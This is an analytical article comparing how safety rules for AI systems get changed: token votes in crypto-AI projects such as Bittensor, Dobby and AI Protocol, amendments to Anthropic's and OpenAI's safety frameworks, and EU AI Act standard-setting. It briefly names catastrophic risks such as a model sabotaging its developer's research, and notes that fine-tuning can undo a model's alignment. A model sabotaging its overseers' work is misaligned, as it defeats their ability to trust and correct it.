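If 32 different people hold the seats, 17 of them have to object within a day or two to stop a change. When 12 are on holiday or not paying attention, 17 of the other 20 have to object. When 16 are absent, the rest cannot stop the change even if they all object. In the old Senate, by contrast, a proposal that senators ignored could not pass.

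There is a reasonable case for this default, since the Triumvirate has already approved the proposal and a needed repair should not have to wait for 17 busy people. But it would also apply to a change that removed a safety limit. The fast route adds to the danger because 24 reviewers could eliminate the delay that the other eight need to raise the alarm or withdraw their money.

The plan has not gone into effect. In May Steeves promised it for the summer (TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*), and a preview copy of Bittensor's documentation described it as live from 24 June. But according to the official plan, updated on 3 August, the system is not yet in use, and the list of releases up to October does not include it. Blockworks reports that Steeves's roadmap sets a target of full decentralisation by around December 2027.

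Apathy has also affected the design of the new system. In early 2026, after months of drafting, few people had joined the discussion about how it should work, according to TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input*.

### Dobby and its community

Sentient, another project that combines AI and blockchains, promises its community control over a model's values. Its Dobby models are versions of Meta's Llama that Sentient trained further to favour personal freedom, libertarian ideas and cryptocurrency. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) calls Dobby the first "loyal" model, meaning one that a community owns, aligns and controls. All three authors work on Sentient, so this is the developer's own account.

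Owning Dobby mainly means being able to recognise it. Sentient trains the model to give unusual answers to secret questions, which the researchers call fingerprints. Owners who know the questions can show that somebody else's model is a copy or descendant of Dobby. That could help them claim a share of the revenue, but it does not give them a vote on what the model may do.

Oh and colleagues do not describe a binding vote on Dobby's values or limits. Sentient trained the model on data from a small campaign that did not use smart contracts. The data included libertarian writing, material about cryptocurrency, and examples intended to keep the model safe, which also taught it to respond in a human-like way instead of flatly refusing. How a model handles harmful requests is a safety rule, and on this account the community supplied material for it while Sentient decided how to combine the data.

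A future vote could change Dobby only by changing its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its answers. The researchers propose to ask the community questions through a smart contract and count each person's answers according to how much they have staked. Someone would then train the model on the answers as examples and release the new weights. As with any vote on a training text, members would depend on whoever trained the model. They would also depend on whoever wrote the questions and decided how much the community's examples should count relative to the rest of the data.

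Sentient has published the weights of one version of Dobby for anyone to download, so a vote to tighten its limits would not change the copies people had already downloaded. The researchers also concede that targeted training can easily undo a model's alignment.

The researchers propose requiring companies that host the model to sign an agreement and leave a deposit. Checkers then pose as ordinary users and ask the secret questions. A host that runs Dobby without registering its use, or retrains it against the community's values, loses the deposit. In the researchers' tests, about 4,000 fingerprints survived further training, compared with fewer than 100 under an older method.

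Fingerprints can show which model a host is using, but not whether the model's answers respect the community's values. A community might vote for "free speech", for example, and then disagree about whether a model violates it by declining to write election propaganda. The deposit deters only hosts who have signed the agreement, and someone planning to misuse a model has little reason to sign.

### AI Protocol's ten-million-token threshold

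The closest example of a token vote on AI safety rules comes from AI Protocol, a platform for AI characters and agents. Holders of its token, ALI, have voted on a constitution for the platform and on guidelines for the responsible creation and use of AI. They have also held two votes on removing AI characters that broke the constitution (AI Protocol's *Phase 3 of Progressive Decentralization* lists them). Removing a character restricts an AI system only on that platform, because the vote decides what the platform hosts. A model behind the character could still behave the same way elsewhere.

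Until January 2026, only AI Protocol's developers could put proposals to a vote. Holders then voted to extend this right to anyone with at least 10 million ALI. The proposal passed by 14.29 million votes to none after one day of voting, and AI Protocol presented the change as the last step to full decentralisation.

If everyone voted with all their tokens, at most one voter can have held the 10 million needed to make a proposal, because two such voters would have cast at least 20 million votes, more than the total. The others approved a rule that still kept them from making proposals.

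They had no right to make proposals before, so they lost nothing, and a threshold does discourage spam. But the rule limits the value of the platform's promise of a binding vote. A thousand people with 9,000 tokens each would hold 9 million ALI, yet they couldn't call a vote on stricter guidelines even if they all wanted one and pooled their tokens.

No documented binding token vote at Bittensor, Sentient or AI Protocol has changed what a model learned in training or had to refuse. Allen and colleagues found a similar limit at Modulus Labs and Giza, which are exploring DAOs for networks that run AI models and prove they ran them correctly. Governance there covers the network's technical settings rather than the models.

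### Voters who bear none of the harm

Allen and colleagues leave open whether a DAO that governs an AI system should be made up of the model's users, technical contributors, safety researchers, investors or the communities it affects. When votes are sold as tokens, they go to people who can and want to buy them. Someone harmed by the model may have no vote because they have never heard of its token.

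Suppose a model refuses to help with hacking, and dropping this limit would earn its token holders $10 million but cost the victims of hacking $50 million. If the victims own no tokens and cannot recover their losses, every holder gains financially by voting to drop the limit. Full turnout wouldn't change the result, and nobody would need to bribe a delegate or buy votes, because the people who would profit from dropping the limit would already control the vote.

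Holders might still vote against the change because they care about the victims or fear damage to the project's reputation. They would also have a financial reason to keep the limit if the victims could sue them for the full $50 million. But Allen and colleagues note that legal liability for collectively governed systems is unclear, and pseudonymous holders would be hard to sue.

Most alternatives to token-weighted voting only redistribute power among holders. In quadratic voting, a person's votes equal the square root of their tokens, so 10,000 tokens give 100 votes and 100 tokens give 10. This helps small holders, but someone with no tokens still has no votes. Like MakerDAO's square-root pay for delegates, it also needs identity checks to stop one holder from posing as many. Conviction voting, in which votes grow with the time a person holds tokens, also excludes non-holders. Delegation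 could give a safety researcher considerable influence, but only while holders chose to delegate their votes to that person.

A DAO could instead give tokens to affected people for free. If they could sell the tokens, many probably would. Non-transferable seats would prevent this, but someone would have to check that each person was real and decide who counted as affected. That might be manageable for a model that advises patients at one hospital, but it would be harder for a model that could help with cyberattacks, because almost anyone could be a victim.

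Allen and colleagues also raise the possibility of letting different communities govern different versions of a model. This suits disagreements about tone or opinion, since people who like Dobby's libertarian views can use it and others can choose another model. It does not prevent harm to outsiders, because if a community votes for a model that will write malware, the malware can be used against people outside that community.

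Who should decide may depend on the decision. Allen and colleagues think wider input could be valuable in deciding which safety tests a model must pass before release, although the technical content would limit how much control a community could have. Safety researchers might judge whether a test detects dangerous behaviour, while people exposed to the danger would have a better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable.

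With funding from OpenAI's programme on democratic input, Inclusive.AI tried DAO methods with people whom technology companies often overlook. It studied how different ways of distributing tokens and counting votes affected the outcome and people's sense of fairness. The project shows that a token vote need not be limited to investors. But Allen and colleagues point out that it and similar efforts used the technology mainly for voting and made no meaningful use of its ability to enforce the result.

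## How Anthropic and OpenAI change their own safety rules

A few office-holders can rewrite the safety framework of Anthropic or OpenAI without asking users, outside investors or the people a model might harm. Their decisions are role-based votes on real AI safety rules, so they are more direct evidence than votes on a DAO's treasury. But they are harder to study, because they aren't recorded on a public ledger as DAO votes are.

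### Who can amend Anthropic's policy

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It covers catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or sabotages the company's own research. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board then approves them "in consultation with" a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

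The Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy and interprets it where the wording is unclear. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, held the post in November 2026. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also a founder, so both people who may propose a change to the policy come from the same small group.

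The board consults the Trust but makes the decision itself. The amendment clause gives the Trust no vote and no minimum time to respond, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish the Trust's advice. The directors vote on a text that two executives bring them. These executives have less control over the agenda than trusted members have in the DAOs where only those members can start a vote, because a board can normally tell its executives what to draft and replace them if they refuse.

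### What the Trust can do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company thought this was not enough because the form does not make directors accountable to the public. It therefore created a trust with places for five trustees and gave it a special class of shares, Class T, which carries the right to elect directors.

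The trustees own no Anthropic shares, and the Trust chooses its own new members. In July 2026 it appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says the Trust's power to elect directors would grow in stages. By the time Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, the Trust could elect and remove a majority of the board. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and would have to elect directors willing to do so.

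The power to elect a majority of the board is weaker than a veto. Suppose the Trust elected four of a board's seven members, and the other three support a proposal to loosen a safety rule. They need only one of the Trust's four directors to join them, even if all five trustees object. The Trust could remove that director afterwards, but the new rule would already be in force. If the change needed the Trust's approval, its supporters would have to persuade three of the five trustees.

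A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, under "failsafe" provisions described in Anthropic's 2023 account on the Harvard forum. The required majority rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic presented the Trust as an experiment that might need correction, which is a fair reason to allow changes. But the provisions give that power to investors, whose financial interests the Trust is supposed to balance.

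### The pledge that version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force until February 2026, opened with a commitment that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level.

As an exception to that pledge, a footnote to the amendment clause allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

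Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made the exception the basis of the policy. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its safety roadmap contains public goals rather than hard commitments.

Two commitments to delay remain, and both depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which at the time meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

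- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

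Neither commitment applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless. The rewrite was meant for this situation, which may be the usual one. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has since written that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Outsiders must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that these reports are useful even when the company goes ahead with a model, because Anthropic can use them to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptable.

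The Trust does have a veto in one case. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report. But if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors create similar risks anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. The trustees can therefore block a particular use of that argument, although they couldn't block the amendment that gave it such a large role. The board could also remove this veto after consulting the trustees.

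### No notice before the change

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety policy on 24 February, the day it took effect, so the public had no time to object to the final text beforehand. Anthropic had promised in its 2025 policy to publish changes before they took effect, but the new policy lets it publish them on the same day.

The approval rule stayed the same, so the rewrite required a proposal from the two executives, consultation with the Trust and a board vote. The changelog entry for version 3.0 doesn't include the board's vote count or the Trust's advice. Outsiders can compare the old and new texts, but they can't tell whether any director or trustee objected.

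California law adds little advance notice of changes. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days after making it. Anthropic also keeps its legal obligations in a separate compliance framework, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

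Anthropic argues that a promise to pause regardless of what other developers do could make everyone less safe. The danger to the world depends on every developer, and one company's pause does not stop the others. If the cautious companies pause and the careless ones continue, it says, the careless ones will set the pace, and the cautious ones will lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

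The argument is reasonable for a single company, but several companies acting on it can together add substantial risk. Suppose careless developers already create a 5% chance of catastrophe, and each of five cautious developers would add one percentage point by going ahead. Each cautious developer can truthfully argue that pausing alone would leave most of the risk in place, but if all five go ahead, the total doubles to 10%.

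Conditional promises don't necessarily solve this. If two companies each promise to be as careful as the other, both keep their promise even if both are careless. One has to commit to being careful first, and an unconditional pledge was a way to do that. Anthropic replies that it will set an example through its own safety work and press for regulation, but it no longer commits to waiting in the meantime.

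Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the rewrite in a list of complaints about Anthropic because it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts Amodei's long reply, which listed costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, including strict filtering of biological questions and a delay to its Mythos model. thezvi agrees that these decisions were costly. They are evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue, but Calvin's complaint was that outsiders can no longer rely on it to do so.

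The timing also weakens Anthropic's case. The company justified the change by the race it feared, which version 3.0 described as having "not yet arisen" but looking likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic could therefore have published a draft and waited a month before adopting the change.

### Five versions in less than five months

By 8 July 2026, 134 days after version 3.0, Anthropic had amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times. The changelog in the latest version shows a mix of changes, whereas a simple takeover of the process by executives with a commercial stake would probably have pushed the policy mostly in one direction.

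| Version | Effective | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Removes the unilateral pledge, adds Risk Reports | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold harder to reach on one reading |
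| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold and staff access to unredacted reports, requires disclosure of redactions | Mixed |

In version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before first putting it into effect with the release of Claude Opus 4. It argued that the excluded insiders had little bearing on the threats the standard was meant to address. That may be right, but changing a standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion. A notice period would have given outside experts time to check the reasoning.

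The threshold for AI research matters more because it defines a "highly capable" model, and so determines when the commitments to delay can apply. In version 3.0 the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress into one. This could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Researchers can double their output without doubling the pace of progress, for instance if they have to wait for computing power. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April.

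In July Anthropic narrowed the definition again. Suppose other sources of improvement were running out and progress would have fallen to half its usual speed, but AI tools doubled it back to the usual speed. AI would then account for half of all progress, yet the company would not have crossed the threshold under version 3.4. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and progress in this example does not accelerate.

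METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, later agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a related assessment reported by NDTV, METR found that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years to October 2025.

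The July amendment took effect a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed. This timing doesn't show that Anthropic moved the threshold to stay below it. On 9 November, the company wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

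Anthropic volunteered that it had met the threshold just before selling shares, which a company trying to avoid its own rule would be unlikely to do. But the declaration also commits Anthropic to less than it would have under the old pledge, because the company now has to delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors have strong safeguards.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and move more than 100 additional employees to safety work. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Version 3.1 already stated explicitly that the company could pause whenever it saw fit, so the delay required no amendment. The delay supports Anthropic's claim that it will slow down without a binding rule, but it does not show what the company would do if a competitor were about to overtake it. The executives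 who decided on the delay can also end it when they are satisfied.

### Seven founders with 50.1% of the votes

In September 2026, Reuters reported on a draft prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering (*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, carried by The Straits Times). Under the draft, a new company called Founder LLC, made up of seven co-founders, would hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

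Anthropic kept this structure in the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Each founder has one vote within Founder LLC and a majority decides, so four people can direct the 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. The founders' voting power does not fall if they sell their own shares or the company issues more, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* described the company at the end of November as recently listed, with its shares at $99.

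The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that these will give each founder about 1.6% of the total vote after the sale, or roughly 11% for all seven. With the special share, the seven have about 61% of the votes if they agree. If they split four to three, the four still direct the special share, and the other three have less than 5% of the vote between them.

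The founders' special share doesn't give them a direct vote on the Responsible Scaling Policy, because the board votes on changes to the policy and shareholders do not. The founders propose changes, and the share lets them elect a minority of the board. The Trust elects the majority, and the special share doesn't count in those elections.

The special Class F share could matter more for the future of the Trust. Suppose changing the Trust without its consent took 75% of shareholders' votes. If the Class F share counted, the seven founders would start with 61% and need only about 35% of everyone else's votes. If only ordinary shares counted, they would start with about 22% and need roughly 68% of the rest. The Class F share could also protect the Trust, since other shareholders could not reach 75% if the founders opposed a change.

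The Trust would then need the founders' goodwill to be safe from shareholders. Anthropic argues that the seven founders are well placed to guard its mission, and they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. But at $99 a share, each founder's stake of about 240 million shares is worth nearly $24 billion, so even the 20% that each may keep is worth almost $5 billion.

### OpenAI's three levels of decision

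Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

Amendments to OpenAI's framework follow the same route. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or a delegate decides. Management can also act without waiting for the group, so the group can't block a change by withholding its opinion. The change stands unless the board steps in, which means that inattentive directors let it through. At Anthropic the board has to approve a change, so the same inattention leaves the old rule in place.

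The April 2025 version was itself a substantial amendment. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's categories of severe risk and moved it to other policies. It also added a clause for the case in which another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only after it has confirmed that the risks in the world have really changed. It must also

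- announce the adjustment publicly,
- judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI's clause resembles the footnote in Anthropic's old policy, and both address the fear of losing a race to a careless rival. The clause is narrower than version 3.0 in one respect, because OpenAI's ordinary requirements stay in place until a competitor does something specific. OpenAI must remain more protective than that competitor, but if the competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI can meet this requirement and still weaken its own safeguards considerably. Management also makes the initial judgement on whether the conditions are met, so the people who can use the exception are the first to decide whether it applies.

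### Five days in November 2023

Both companies rely on a board to correct management. OpenAI's board tried to do so on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The vote tested whether directors could enforce a decision against people with money at stake, though it concerned a person rather than a safety rule.

When the board dismissed Altman, a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its directors, unusually, had no duty to increase investors' profits. Altman had helped design this arrangement so that the company could develop AI without ordinary commercial pressure, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Nobody outside the board had a formal vote on his dismissal.

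Investors and employees put pressure on OpenAI's board after it dismissed Altman as chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to Altman and to staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them owned equity in the company, which investors valued at more than $80 billion, and that value would have collapsed if the staff had left. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal.

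Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman lost their seats. TIME counts two out of three, apparently leaving out Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who voted for the dismissal but then changed his mind and signed the employees' letter.

WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority but that concerns about product safety had not caused Altman's dismissal. The board gave staff very little explanation, which made it hard for anyone to take its side. Employees may have acted partly from loyalty to Altman or from a belief that the decision was unfair. Describing the episode as investors defeating safety would therefore be too simple.

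Still, a board doesn't control a company in practice if the staff and main investor can make it collapse by leaving. The directors had enough votes, but their decision depended on the staff continuing to work and the investor continuing to provide funding. A DAO vote held off the blockchain similarly depends on key holders to carry it out. A board that rejected a profitable change to a safety framework might face the same pressure.

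Anthropic's investors saw the parallel at once, and its general counsel at the time, Brian Israel, spent that weekend assuring them and the company's clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. That assurance should worry anyone who expects the Trust to confront management. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* thought that Anthropic's board could legally dismiss its chief executive even at great cost to shareholders, provided it followed a reasonable process, but doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice.

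### The safety powers that survived at OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who obtained several safety commitments.

The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This duty is stricter than in an ordinary public benefit corporation, where directors may weigh the two against each other.

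The Safety and Security Committee became a committee of the Foundation. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend meetings of the company's board but doesn't sit on it. The committee can require extra safeguards and can stop the release of a model even when the Preparedness Framework would allow it. It can't write a stricter framework by itself, but if the company loosens the framework, the committee can still block releases.

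The committee's veto over releases has limits. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so the two boards were hardly independent. Blocking a release may also come too late if the model is already dangerous while the company is using it internally. And the committee would face the same employees and investors as the board did in 2023, though a blocked release threatens one product rather than the whole company.

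### Notice, delay, veto and published votes

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a change | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposal and makes a recommendation |
| Who decides | Board, after consulting the Trust | Chief executive or delegate |
| Notice to the public | New text published by the day it takes effect | No advance notice required |
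| Mandatory delay | None | None |
| Independent veto over the change | None | None, though the board can reverse it |
| Independent veto over a release | Trust, if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks | Safety and Security Committee |
| Votes published | Not required | Not required |

Neither company has a mandatory delay before a rule change takes effect, as Uniswap does. During such a delay, outsiders could point out mistakes and employees could object. At Anthropic, trustees could also warn directors that they would lose their seats.

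Publishing votes would help the trustees too. If six of seven directors approve a change and one of the Trust's appointees objects, the public can't learn of the objection from the amended text. A published count would show that the decision was disputed, and a written dissent would give reasons that outsiders could examine. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) already ends with a commentary from the Trust, but a comment in an annual report may appear many months after the change it concerns.

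One argument for keeping individual votes private is that directors may speak more frankly when they don't expect employees or investors to campaign against them. The events at OpenAI show how strong such a campaign can be. Publishing the count without names would preserve some of that protection.

### Is this capture?

Under a literal reading of the definition, Anthropic's procedure is already partly captured, because the people who propose changes to the rules have a very large private stake in the company the rules constrain. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides on changes to limits on his own products. Neither company hides this, and a voluntary policy has to start with the people who run the business.

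The argument for letting companies change their own safety rules is that those responsible for a risky technology must be able to correct their rules quickly. Anthropic's early experience supports this. Its first policy required full testing at least every three months, but the company found that this deadline led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, so it changed the interval to six months. An outsider with a veto might have seen only that Anthropic wanted to test half as often and blocked the change.

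That example justifies letting insiders draft the rules and revise them often, but not doing so without notice, because a six-month interval would have been just as sensible after a month of public comment. Even in an emergency, a company can nearly always tighten its practice first and amend the text later. For example, Anthropic delayed its next model in November without changing the policy.

Loosening a rule immediately is harder to defend. If a competitor's release made a safeguard pointless, waiting a month to loosen it could lose the company money and market share. But both companies justify these exceptions by their effect on safety, so they would have to explain why waiting makes the public less safe. In February 2026, Anthropic itself described the danger as lying in the future.

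Requiring the Trust's consent before Anthropic loosens any rule would be a stronger safeguard, but three cautious trustees could then preserve a rule that had become useless or harmful. The trustees would also need enough information to judge technical changes. Version 3.2 helps by requiring Anthropic to brief them regularly and allowing them to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

If Anthropic wrote such a requirement into its Responsible Scaling Policy, the board could delete it under the same clause it used for version 3.0. Anthropic could instead make it a right of the Trust's Class T share in its certificate of incorporation. Delaware law generally requires the holders of a class of shares to approve a change that takes away that class's special rights. The board and the founders would then need the Trust's agreement to remove the requirement, unless shareholders could use the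 failsafe to overrule the Trust.

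## Votes on the technical standards behind the EU AI Act

Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite their own safety policies, but a company that sells AI systems in the European Union must also obey the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024. Its most demanding duties concern high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, use suitable data and make human oversight possible. Many of these duties are vague. For example, the remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act doesn't define how much risk that allows.

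Legislators left such details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Providers don't have to follow these standards, but those that do get a "presumption of conformity", as *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) explains, meaning the law presumes they have met the matching duty. Providers that don't must work out for themselves what the Act requires and hope that regulators agree. Most companies will probably follow the standards for this reason, so votes on them are in practice votes on AI safety rules.

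Suppose a standard told providers to compare a hiring program's error rates for men and women but set no limit on the difference. A provider could find a large gap and still comply. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, warned in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that a company can meet every requirement while the harm remains.

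### From draft to legal effect

CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, the Commission asked them for standards to support the Act. The committee works under the general rules of CEN-CENELEC (2026).

Working groups write the drafts. National bodies appoint their members as individual experts, so an employee of Microsoft doesn't formally speak for Microsoft or for a country. The committee above them has one delegation per country. Its chair, who has no vote, judges whether there is enough agreement to send a draft out. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. A determined minority can therefore slow a draft, but a majority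 of the national members can eventually send it forward.

The draft then goes to a twelve-week Enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body and the national bodies vote. The committee has to consider every comment. If the committee changes the technical content, the new text goes to an eight-week Formal Vote, in which national bodies can only approve, reject or abstain. After that, technical changes are possible only in exceptional cases. When both votes are held, opponents have at least 20 weeks to find mistakes and lobby national bodies. Most of that time passes while the text can still change, whereas a timelock in a DAO starts after approval.

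Either CEN or CENELEC leads on each draft, and the leader's voting formula applies. In CEN, a standard passes if at least 55% of the national bodies voting are in favour and their countries have at least 65% of the voting countries' total population. CENELEC requires a simple majority of the bodies and 71% of a weighted vote. According to MDWiki's *European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization*, Malta has three weighted votes and Denmark seven, although Denmark has about eleven times as many people. Neither formula counts abstentions or requires a quorum, so a body that doesn't vote leaves the decision to the others.

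For standards that the Commission has requested, a second count includes only the votes of "Blue-type" members, mainly the national bodies of EU countries. If the two counts conflict, the second decides the result (CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*).

If all 27 EU bodies vote under CEN's formula, Germany, France and Italy can together defeat a standard that the other 24 support, because they have nearly half of the EU's population. Any 13 bodies can also defeat it, because the remaining 14 make up only 52% of the total. Even the 13 smallest countries, with about a tenth of the EU's population, could do this. A company that wanted to stop a standard could therefore try to influence a few large national committees or many small ones.

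Following an approved standard gives no presumption of conformity with the Act until the European Commission has assessed the standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. This gives the Commission nearly a veto, and it can also issue its own "common specifications" if the standards are deficient. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it wasn't planning any at that stage. Once a standard's reference is published, national governments and the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

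Four organisations take part with EU funding but without a vote: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for environmental interests and Small Business Standards for smaller companies. They can send experts to the working groups and comment on drafts. The Commission's grants, which have to cover their work on standards in every field, average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC. The organisations still have some influence over the drafts. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management, and ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS mostly observes.

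### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the experts and their employers. Their internal platform shows only which national body appointed each person, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else took part. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, therefore searched LinkedIn and other websites, where it found 143 people who claimed to be involved in JTC 21 or whom others described as involved.

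| Group | People | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The campaign group added the first two rows together and concluded that corporations and consultancies supply 55% of the members. It had reason to combine them, since consultants don't have to disclose their clients and some may speak for technology companies, but the category would also include a consultant who advises hospitals. The figure also doesn't show that the largest technology companies hold a majority. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, and nearly a quarter, about 13 people in the whole sample, came from US ones.

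The sample is also incomplete, since the Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, the search missed 57. The true share of corporations and consultancies could then be anywhere from 39%, if none of the missing experts belonged to them, to 68%, if all did. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect a bias in who advertises their membership. That seems optimistic, because consultants can use LinkedIn to attract clients and so have more to gain than civil servants from mentioning the committee there.

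According to the Commission, however, a later questionnaire shows that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent it to its members in March 2025. The group's chair comes from ETUC, a trade union confederation, so the group had no obvious motive to understate industry's role. But the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission gave no exact shares or response rate in its reply.

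The two counts may be compatible. If all 24 consultants in the campaign group's sample described themselves as independent, 62% of that sample would fall outside industry. The European Commission has also changed its own description, acknowledging in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025) that industry still supplied most participants.

Neither count measures influence over the vote, because the national bodies cast the votes. Each forms its position in a "mirror committee", and business is strongly represented in the few published membership lists. Industry has more than half of the seats on the French committee and 30 of 52 on the Dutch one. Only two of the British committee's 89 members come from civil society. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people actually follow the work and at most five write the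 standards.

A large company can also join national committees in several countries at once. Shrishak said that if he were such a company, he would send his best people to Germany and France and repeat the message everywhere else. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. They have to present the position their national committee agreed on, but they can help shape it. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, described experts from the same company but different countries defending each other's comments. A chair looking for consensus could mistake this for broad international support.

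People outside industry also face practical obstacles. One participant from a non-profit waited nine months for access to documents. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the long, highly technical process limits the representation of weaker groups, especially when drafting moves to international bodies.

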